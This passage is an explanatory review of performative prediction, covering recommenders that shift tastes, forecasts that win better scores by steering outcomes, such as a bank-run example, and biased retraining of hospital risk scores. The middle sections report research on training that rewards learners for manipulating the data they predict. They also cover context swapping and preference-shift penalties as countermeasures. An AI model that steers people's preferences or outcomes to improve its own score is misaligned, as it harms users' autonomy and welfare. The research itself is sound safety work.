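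An earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimates that going back to matrix factorization would reduce engagement by 4 percent, that ranking by popularity would reduce it by 12 percent, and that both changes would make viewing less varied. These estimates come from a model of viewer choice that the researchers checked against a randomized experiment. Many of the simulations use these two older methods, so they may exaggerate how much a current recommender concentrates demand. Only simulations have so far shown the gradual rise in similarity and popularity over repeated retraining.

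### When recommendations change what people like

In most of these simulations, recommendations affect what people choose but not their underlying tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study what happens if tastes change too. They represent a person's interest in an item by a number μ, which can be positive or negative, and set the probability of a click at 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). An interest of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gives 73 percent. Each time the system displays the item, a click raises the interest by a small step, and no click lowers it by the same step.

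At an interest of 1, clicks are more common than non-clicks, so the interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. With a step of 0.01, the interest takes about 500 displays on average to go from 1 to 5, where the person clicks 99 percent of the time. An interest that starts at −1 tends to fall in the same way until the person almost never clicks on the item.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if a recommender keeps displaying an item forever, interest in it will go to one extreme or the other and stay there. The proof covers a wide class of processes, those in which each change in interest is limited in size and interest far from zero is always pushed further away by more than some fixed amount on average. The recommender can then only change how fast this happens. The only way to prevent it is to limit how many times each item is displayed, which requires a steady supply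 of new items.

To compare speeds, they simulated one person and 100 items for 5,000 steps, with five items displayed at each step. The step size varied between items, and for some it was negative, so clicking made the person less interested. Interests drifted fastest when the system displayed the items whose interest changed most per click. Drift was second fastest under a system that was given the person's exact current interests and displayed the top five items. It was slower under two systems that had to learn from clicks, because they used some displays for exploration, trying items they had little data on. Random recommendations produced the slowest drift. Under every system except the random one, both the displays and the strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

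More accurate predictions therefore made the drift faster, and exploration generally slowed it. But adding a little random noise to the system that knew the person's interests sped up the drift, because the noise occasionally uncovered items that reinforced themselves faster than the current five. More noise slowed it again. Adding new items at a steady rate stopped the drift under random recommendations and under both learning systems, but not under the two systems with perfect information, which kept recommending the same favorites.

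A platform could use these results to slow the drift if it exists. They aren't evidence that it does, because the simulation assumes that clicks reinforce interest. If people instead tire of what they see too often, so that each display moves their interest part of the way back to its usual level, their interest settles rather than drifting without limit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that testing this on real people is difficult, since a platform observes clicks rather than interest. Only the fastest of their recommenders was designed to change people's tastes. Whether a system could learn to do this because it is rewarded for the result is a separate question.

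### What predicted watch time settles on

If some part of people's taste does stay fixed, repeated retraining can find it even when the platform's own influence is much stronger. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves this using the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. Hardt writes the average watch time as

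αf* + βf,

where f is the deployed prediction for a video and f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The number α is the strength of this signal, and β is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

The platform retrains by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For a video with average watch time m, it therefore looks for the prediction a that minimizes (a − m)² + δa². The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the average watch time for m gives the next prediction:

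f_next = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

Retraining stops changing the prediction when f_next = f, which happens at

f = αf*/(1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point when |β| is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. A penalty also raised the limit on ε in the credit example. Hardt's result also shows that the predictions end up proportional to the stable signal.

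If α = 1 and β = 1.5, each additional minute of predicted watch time adds 1.5 minutes of actual watch time. Video A has a stable signal of 2 minutes and video B has a stable signal of 1 minute, but the first model wrongly ranks B above A, predicting 0 minutes for A and 8 for B.

| Retrainings | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 1 | B, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 6.5 |
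| 2 | 5 | 20.5 | 1.75 | 5.38 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 48.6 | 2.73 | 3.90 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 111.9 | 3.29 | 3.07 |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 4 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit and B stays ahead forever, because the platform keeps amplifying its original mistake. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 2f*, and A overtakes B at the sixth retraining.

If the platform uses predictions only to rank videos, it can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that for any positive β, the relative sizes of the predictions then converge to those of the stable signal, unless the first model was the exact opposite of that signal. Convergence can be slow. If 90 percent of a click depends on the platform's ranking and 10 percent on the video's quality, the error shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so it could take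 22 retrainings to remove nine-tenths of the error.

The settled predictions in the table get the ratio between A and B right, but they are too low. People watch A for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes and B for 4, twice as long as predicted. An advertiser who paid according to these predictions would pay for only half the viewing. An engineer who noticed the error and removed the penalty would restart the runaway growth.

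The platform can correct the size if it knows β, and Hardt shows how to estimate β from three successive models. A's prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.75, so β is the ratio of these changes times 1 + δ, or 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The estimate works only if nothing else changes between rounds. Even then, correcting for β = 1.5 gives −2f*, the only stable prediction for the unpenalized problem, which would give every video a negative watch time and rank the best ones last.

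Unequal feedback is a bigger problem for ranking. Suppose the platform's display has no effect on A, so its β is 0, while B's is still 1.5. With δ = 1, the prediction for A settles at 2/2 = 1 and the prediction for B at 1/0.5 = 2. B then ranks first permanently, although its stable signal is half as strong as A's. Hardt's general formula allows for such differences in feedback, and under it the settled predictions need not follow the stable signal. Such differences seem likely on a real platform, since a prominent position probably helps an unknown video more than one that people already search for by name.

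The proof also assumes that the platform keeps showing every video to some viewers and has enough data to learn each video's average watch time exactly. The first assumption leaves out the original problem with the log, that an item nobody sees produces no clicks. A video that starts with a low prediction and disappears from the homepage will not recover as A does in the table, however good it is.

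The result also does not show that retraining makes people better off. Mathematically, the stable signal is the part of watch time that the model does not affect. Hardt suggests that it might represent a video's quality, but if a misleading title keeps people watching for ten minutes wherever the video appears, the signal includes those ten minutes too.

Finally, some part of users' taste has to lie outside the platform's influence. If α is 0, there is no signal to find, because the penalty shrinks every prediction to zero and rescaling preserves the platform's initial ranking. The theorem is hard to apply to Jiang and colleagues' model for a related reason: each display changes the interest that later predictions have to match. Even a signal that holds steady for months of retraining could partly result from what the platform recommended in earlier years.

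## When a predictor gains by influencing people

Retraining a recommender on clicks can change what people like, but each round only fits the latest clicks and does not reward a model for causing the change. Minimizing performative risk instead evaluates each candidate model on the data that would result from deploying it, so a model can lower its loss by making people easier to predict.

The formula for performative risk shows where this gain comes from. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the candidate's risk into two parts:

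PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in loss once people respond to the candidate, and reducing that is steering. Retraining minimizes only the first term. In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the first term by 0.018 but lowers the bracket by 0.027.

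Sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction is to influence people, as when an alarm warns drivers of an impending crash so that they can avoid it. This influence becomes a problem when a lower loss doesn't mean a better outcome for those people.

### Exaggerated forecasts that lower the loss

Suppose a health agency publishes the percentage of patients that a drug will help, and a placebo effect moves the actual percentage toward the forecast. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study yes-or-no outcomes of this kind. In their model, when the feedback is positive,

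recovery rate = (1 − α) × uninfluenced rate + α × forecast,

where α is the strength of the influence. The agency can always be exactly right by publishing the uninfluenced rate. But as in the coin example, an exaggerated forecast can have a lower squared loss, because it pushes the rate toward 0 or 100 percent, where the outcome varies less. The table applies the paper's formula to four drugs.

| Influence α | Uninfluenced rate | Forecast with lowest loss | Recovery rate after that forecast | Its loss | Loss of accurate forecast |
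|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 20% | 27.5% | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 100% | 76% | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0% | 24% | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The loss falls by the same amount whether the forecast helps patients or harms them. In the last two rows, drugs whose uninfluenced rates differ by 4 percentage points end up 52 points apart. Retraining from an accurate forecast would keep both drugs at their uninfluenced rates. An α of 0.5 is implausibly large for a placebo, since a confident forecast would then let a useless drug cure half its patients. But the smaller distortion appears at any positive α unless the uninfluenced rate is exactly 50 percent.

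Minimizing performative risk looks better when the feedback is negative. Suppose a road would be clear 70 percent of the time if forecasts had no influence, but forecasts of a clear road attract drivers. With α = −0.25, a service that ignores this effect forecasts 70 percent, and the road is clear 60 percent of the time. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 60 percent, which leaves the road clear 62.5 percent of the time. This forecast is more accurate and changes the traffic less.

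### Why a good score can reward a bank run

People who pay for forecasts often use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Under squared loss, which is one such rule, if a storm has a 10 percent chance, forecasting 10 percent gives an average loss of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for forecasting zero and 0.90 for forecasting 100 percent. This works because the forecast doesn't affect the storm.

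Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, which makes the actual probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are accurate because they make the product zero. The table gives the average squared loss for these three forecasts and two inaccurate ones.

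| Published probability | Actual probability | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that the bank run is certain. The announcement makes the run very likely, though it still overstates the probability by 5.4 percentage points. A forecast of 10 percent would have been accurate and would probably have left the bank standing, but it would have scored worse.

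Other proper scoring rules have the same defect. A rule is strictly proper if only an accurate forecast scores best when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every such rule, people could respond to forecasts, even mildly, in a way that makes an inaccurate forecast score best. They also simulated 948 random responses with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was off by the equivalent of moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

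With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly people respond to predictions can create a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the stakes become very uneven. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

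Retraining avoids this problem because it treats the outcome probabilities as fixed when choosing the next forecast, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them. If the newspaper keeps publishing the probability that its last forecast produced, its forecast ends up at 10 percent if it started below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it started above. Both final forecasts are accurate, so the bank's fate depends on the newspaper's first forecast.

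*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) starts from situations in which no forecast can be accurate. For example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases might lead the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases might lead to no distancing and many cases. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can both be right. Ordinary scoring still fails because the forecaster can influence which policy the government chooses, and therefore which forecast is scored.

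One proposed solution is to score the forecast on an estimate of the squared gap between it and the actual probability, which leaves out the variance that makes extreme outcomes attractive. For two independent yes-or-no outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast p, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to this squared gap. The estimate is easy to calculate for a drug forecast, which covers thousands of patients. The method doesn't work for a single bank, because one yes-or-no outcome isn't enough to estimate the squared gap without bias.

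### How an outer training loop can reward steering

In these examples, someone searches for the forecast that scores best after people respond. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and if people respond only after the model is scored, influencing them can't improve its score in that round, though it can in a later one. In the two-round version of Tsoy and colleagues' model, with an uninfluenced recovery rate of 70 percent, α = 0.4 and a weight of 0.9 on the second round, the best first forecast is 78 percent. This forecast increases the first round's loss, but it also raises the recovery rate to 73 percent, which makes the second round easier to predict.

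Engineers might therefore try to prevent steering by training a model only on its immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning algorithm itself causes in the data.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variance from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared loss but lowers the loss at the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never predicted above 0.5.

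The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains several learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5. No learner had to work out how its predictions affected the next step, because if one drifted above 0.5 by chance, its later losses fell and the outer loop copied it.

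In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. The learner was trained only on the current reward, so it should have defected, and without the outer loop it did. With the outer loop and a large population, it often cooperated.

A longer time horizon explains only part of this, because the outer loop had the same effect even when it compared the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploited a correlation between cooperating and having a high reward, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too.

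They found the same mistake in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its data mostly showed cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked better, although defecting would have earned 0.5 more after either action. Recommenders make a similar error when they count clicks they caused as evidence of users' taste.

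To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward now, the benefit goes to whichever learner enters that copy next, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping nearly eliminated the unwanted behavior in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some runs with small populations and short intervals.

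Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendations, in which displaying an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. The researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy, because a more accurate one might change readers more however it was trained. Population-based training was associated with more change above 60 percent accuracy and less change below it. Context swapping's success in the simple tests is therefore weak evidence that it would protect users of a real platform.

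A company can create an outer loop without population-based training by testing several recommenders on separate groups of users and keeping the one with the most engagement. A recommender that makes its own group easier to please then has an advantage. This advantage is most likely when users stay in the same group for months.

### Does steering require an intention?

These learners don't need a goal to steer outcomes. Copying the learners with the lowest losses is enough to produce this behavior. Similarly, an engineer could choose the bank forecast in the table by comparing losses, without knowing what a bank run is. The word "incentive" suggests more than this because it usually applies to someone who wants something. It can also direct attention to the wrong cause, since recommenders can change people's interests without being rewarded for doing so.

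Krueger and colleagues define "incentive" more narrowly. An incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, and training reveals it if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behavior more often than by chance. This definition is useful because it leads to testable predictions. Adding an outer loop changed the learners' behavior although the loss stayed the same, and context swapping largely reversed the change in the simple tests. "Incentive" therefore reasonably describes what a training procedure rewards, but an incentive is not evidence that the trained model wants anything.

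When Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest, they assume that the forecaster has beliefs, which the forecast can match or misreport. Their calculations don't need that assumption. A system that pursued influence as a goal of its own might look for new ways to influence people after engineers changed its training. The experiments here do not test for such a goal.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

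Besides changing the training procedure, designers can discourage steering by measuring how a recommender would change people's preferences and penalizing it for unwanted changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose this approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can estimate each user's current preferences and predict the next choice. To test a new recommender, they simulate its next list, the user's choice and the resulting preferences over many steps.

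They then use two rough standards to judge which changes are acceptable, the preferences a user started with and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. Choices that still appeal to a user with those preferences count as safe. In training, the penalized recommender is rewarded equally for appealing to the user's current preferences, starting preferences and preferences under random recommendations.

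The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain preferences. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by moving users toward those preferences. The table gives total engagement over a simulated session, judged by each set of preferences. Short-term recommenders maximize the immediate score, while long-term ones maximize the total.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
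|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it led people to choose items that would not have appealed to them with their original preferences. The short-term recommender also changed preferences, though less. The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree.

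The researchers got these results using the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which no real platform knows. When they estimated the rules from past choices instead, the penalized recommender still did better, but the unpenalized long-term recommender looked safer than it was. Its estimated score under the random-recommendation standard was 2.05, while its true score was −1.09. A platform could use the method to compare recommenders, but a good score wouldn't prove that a recommender is safe.

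Krueger and colleagues object that penalties of this kind add a reward for preserving preferences. They usually prefer only to remove the reward for changing them, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues' penalty can lower a recommender's score for introducing someone to jazz, even if the person is glad of it. The random standard allows for some change, but a random feed also influences people, and it is hard to see why its influence should count as natural. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

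### Measuring the power of a search engine

A platform can gain little from steering if people hardly respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's power as the most that it could change people's behavior on average by acting differently. For n people,

power = the largest value over all alternatives a of (1/n) Σ E|zᵢ(now) − zᵢ(a)|,

where zᵢ is an outcome such as whether person i clicks a link, and E is an average over chance. The answer depends on which alternatives and outcomes an investigator includes. In the authors' theoretical model, power is greatest under a monopoly. It rises when a firm can personalize its actions and falls when people have other services to choose from.

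Sensitivity ε measures the response to a change in a model's parameters, which outsiders rarely know. Power can be easier to measure because measuring it means comparing visible actions. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured it for online search with a browser extension that rearranged the results before the page appeared. The extension randomly chose an arrangement for each search, so the researchers needed no access to the search engine's algorithm. Over five months from September 2023, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly 99 percent were on Google.

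Swapping the first two results cut the original first result's share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it to third place cut its share by 27 percentage points, or more than half its clicks. On pages with shopping boxes, adding ads and boxes and moving the first result down one place together reduced its clicks by 66 percent. This estimate is less certain because only 3.2 percent of the clicks came from such pages.

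In every arrangement, the result shown first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained on raw clicks would therefore tend to keep its existing order, and even a poor ranking could be nearly stable. Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there, so Google's order did reflect relevance to some extent.

The researchers chose these rearrangements with a European antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own comparison shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that a rival service gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and that 70 percent of those visitors arrive when it ranks first or second. If a layout change reduces clicks in these positions by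 53 percent, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the rival's traffic. The 70 percent is an assumption, but the 80 percent is within the range for 2022, when Google supplied up to 82 percent of such services' visitors in the European Economic Area.

This is strong evidence that a deployed system can redirect clicks, but the volunteers, whom the researchers knew or contacted, may not represent search users in general. The experiment assumes that one search does not affect behavior in the next, so it does not measure lasting changes in taste. It also cannot show whether Google's training rewards such changes.

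### What deployed systems have shown by late 2026

Outsiders can rarely test this on a platform. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), companies constantly run large experiments but usually don't disclose them and seldom let academics take part. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) concludes from a large randomized field experiment that standard tests, which usually measure immediate responses, miss what happens as users and the recommender react to each other.

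A longer test does not solve the problem if it measures only engagement. The 60-day Netflix experiment compared subscribers who received updates to the recommender with a group that kept the old version. If subscribers watch more after such updates, the recommender may have matched their existing tastes better or changed those tastes. To separate the two, Netflix could afterwards show both groups the same random selection of titles and compare what they chose. A difference would show that the recommender had changed people's choices even outside its own recommendations. Researchers would need another comparison to show that training had rewarded that change, such as Krueger and colleagues' test of recommenders with and without the outer loop at the same accuracy. No published field experiment described here makes either comparison, so the evidence that training rewards recommenders for changing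 tastes still comes from simulations.

Influence also makes a system's later records harder to learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In its example, an agency predicts which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time and offers those people training. If the training works, the predictions turn out wrong, and the next model learns from people the agency has already helped. The paper proves an upper bound on how much worse a model can perform on the whole population than on its sample. This bound loosens as the agency sends more people to training.

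## Hospital risk scores: treatment that hides the risk

Hospitals have the same problem as the employment agency. Staff use a risk score to decide whom to treat, and when the treatment works, the patients with high scores do well. The better it works, the more their original scores look wrong. A model retrained on these patients' records then gives similar patients low scores. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that the success of medical risk models would cause this problem.

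Suppose a group of patients has a 30 percent risk of a serious complication without a preventive treatment and a 10 percent risk with it. Staff treat anyone whose risk score is above 20 percent. The hospital sees 1,000 of these patients a year and retrains its model every year on the latest records.

| Year | Score | Do staff treat? | Complications | Next year's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | yes | 100 | 10% |
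| 2 | 10% | no | 300 | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | yes | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | no | 300 | 30% |

Each model correctly describes the year before. But without some correction, staff will continue indefinitely to treat these patients only every other year, much as the bank's forecasts alternated in the repayment-plan example. On average, 200 patients a year have the complication, twice as many as if staff always treated them. Fitting the model to all the years so far does not help here. Starting from one untreated year, it gives scores of 30, 20, 23.3, 20, 22 and 20 percent, which are still above the threshold only every other year.

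A real hospital would probably notice swings this large, but the effect is harder to see when a score combines dozens of factors. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that makes emergency admissions more likely. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them need emergency care. If the hospital then fits a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the model underestimates the drug's danger.

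### What repeated retraining settles on

Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more treatment, so the risk falls smoothly as the score rises. Exactly one score is then stable. As in the one-number lending model with a negative response, whether the scores settle there depends on how strongly the risk reacts. They do if a one-point rise in the score always lowers the risk by less than a point. If it lowers the risk by a point or more at the stable score, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at the stable one.

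Even when the scores settle, patients may get too little treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent with full treatment, where staff treat in proportion to the score. Suppose each point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to remove two-thirds of a point of actual risk. With repeated retraining, the score goes from 50 percent to 16.7, 38.9 and 24.1, and eventually settles at 30. That score is performatively stable and equals the patient's actual risk under the treatment it prompts. But if staff had acted on the untreated risk of 50 percent, they would have brought the actual risk down to 16.7 percent.

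Treatment guided by a settled score can also use a fixed budget badly, even when the score has no prediction error. In an example from Liley and colleagues, half the patients have an untreated risk of 27 percent and the other half 73 percent. Treatment guided by the settled score leaves an average risk of 42.8 percent. Spending the same budget entirely on the high-risk half leaves a slightly lower average of 42.3 percent.

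The loop instead makes predictions self-fulfilling when staff reserve a scarce treatment for patients who are likely to survive. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such deaths, the retrained model predicts a zero percent chance, and further retraining does not change it. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

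### Why a better model can look worse

Liley and colleagues show in a simulation that a hospital can switch to a better statistical method and still not avoid the bias. Their first, crude model divided patients into two groups and gave everyone in a group the same score, 73 percent or 20 percent. Its predictions were off by 12.4 percentage points on average. A logistic regression was off by 5.6 points when fitted to patients whose care no score had guided, but by 19.7 points when fitted to patients whose care the crude score had guided. A hospital comparing the 19.7-point error with the crude model's might go back to the crude model.

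The simulated treatment was very strong. It lowered a risk factor by 1.4 standard deviations in the high-scoring group, while the same factor rose by 1.8 in the other group, as if staff had shifted their attention to the high-scoring patients. Real treatments would usually distort the records less.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated treatment using real records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often staff followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. They set each model's alarm to catch 90 percent of the patients who would have the bad outcome, and measured specificity, the share of the other patients for whom the alarm stayed off.

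A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after a single retraining. If specificity fell from 80 to 60 percent, a relative loss of 25 percent, false alarms among 1,000 patients who survive would double from 200 to 400.

Hospitals also use several models at once, and each can spoil the data for the others. When the researchers put a kidney-injury model into use and then trained a model to predict deaths, the second model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When both models ran at the same time, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. Treating a kidney injury can prevent a death, so the death model's data then include patients with failing kidneys who survived. In a statement published by Medical Xpress (2023), Akhil Vaid called this "a model-eat-model world" and recommended keeping track of which patients a prediction has affected.

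The wide ranges reflect assumptions about staff and treatments, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a score or how much that will help patients. The study is therefore good evidence that the damage can be large with realistic patients, but it does not show how large it is in any particular hospital.

### A harmful model can become more accurate

Vaid and colleagues measure damage to the predictions, but a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The center decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors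 have the worst prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond best to radiation.

The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Suppose that in this example half the patients have slow tumors and a 60 percent chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumors and a 40 percent chance with radiotherapy but only 20 percent without. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the center withdraws it from the patients with fast tumors, 100 more patients in every 1,000 die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The AUC rises because using the model lowered survival among patients with fast tumors,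 which widened the gap between the two groups.

A helpful model can show the opposite pattern and look useless. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have the 30 percent risk from the first example and half have a 10 percent risk. A model that tells the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.66. Staff use it to treat the high-risk half, whose risk drops to 10 percent. The AUC then falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance, even though the treatment guided by the model prevented half of all complications.

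Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC go with harm when a single yes-or-no feature decides the treatment.

| Whom staff treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | nobody | harm | benefit |
| Patients at high risk | everybody | benefit | harm |
| Patients with good prospects | nobody | benefit | harm |
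| Patients with good prospects | everybody | harm | benefit |

Few hospitals could apply the table directly, because real scores use many features and hospitals have usually treated only some patients. The table still shows that a steady or rising AUC is not evidence of safety.

Calibration is no better as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, staff either have not changed anyone's treatment or have changed it only where it makes no difference, so a score that helps patients has to become miscalibrated. They recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers give the score to some doctors or hospital units but not others and compare how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the best test but note that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

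### Withholding the score from some patients

Such a trial shows whether a score helps. To retrain the score without bias, a hospital can use a similar design permanently. It withholds the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set, and trains the next model only on their data. Staff still examine these patients and can give them any treatment, but the score does not influence the decision.

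In the example with 1,000 patients a year, suppose the hospital withholds scores for 100 of them, and staff don't give those patients the preventive treatment as a result. The 100 patients have 30 complications instead of 10. The model trained on them keeps predicting a risk of about 30 percent, so staff keep treating the other 900, who have 90 complications. The total is 120 a year, compared with an average of 200 under ordinary retraining, but it includes 20 complications that the score would have prevented.

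A smaller group would spare some of these patients but make the next model less reliable. With a hold-out set of 20, there is a 24 percent chance that four or fewer have the complication. The next score would then be 20 percent or lower, and staff would stop treating everyone for a year. With 100 patients the chance is below 2 percent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of holding out n of N patients as

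cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. They prove that a best size exists if more data always improve the score, with diminishing returns, and enough data make it better than no score.

They also compare the long-run costs when risks drift over time. Under their assumptions, the additional cost of imperfect scores grows in proportion to the number of patients, N, if the hospital either never updates the model or retrains it on everyone. With a hold-out set, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). At that rate, a health system eight times as large would have four times the additional cost instead of eight. This advantage matters most for national scores such as ASPRE, which estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, to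 help doctors decide who should take aspirin.

A hospital still has to withhold the score from some patients, even if it can train on others who got a high score but no treatment. Doctors may have left those others untreated because they looked healthier than their records suggested, or because they were too frail. Weighting records by the chance of observation, as in the Oakland repair, would require knowing how likely each patient was to go untreated, and the hospital can be certain of that only if a random draw decided who was treated. Even a random hold-out set can fail if doctors learn which patients tend to score highly and start treating similar patients without a score. Assigning whole clinics to the hold-out set reduces this problem.

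### Is it ethical to withhold a useful score?

Randomly withholding a score conflicts with a doctor's duty to do the best for each patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that withholding can still be right, because the alternative is a score that gets worse for everybody. Ordinary retraining also harms patients, though nobody selects or counts the patients it harms.

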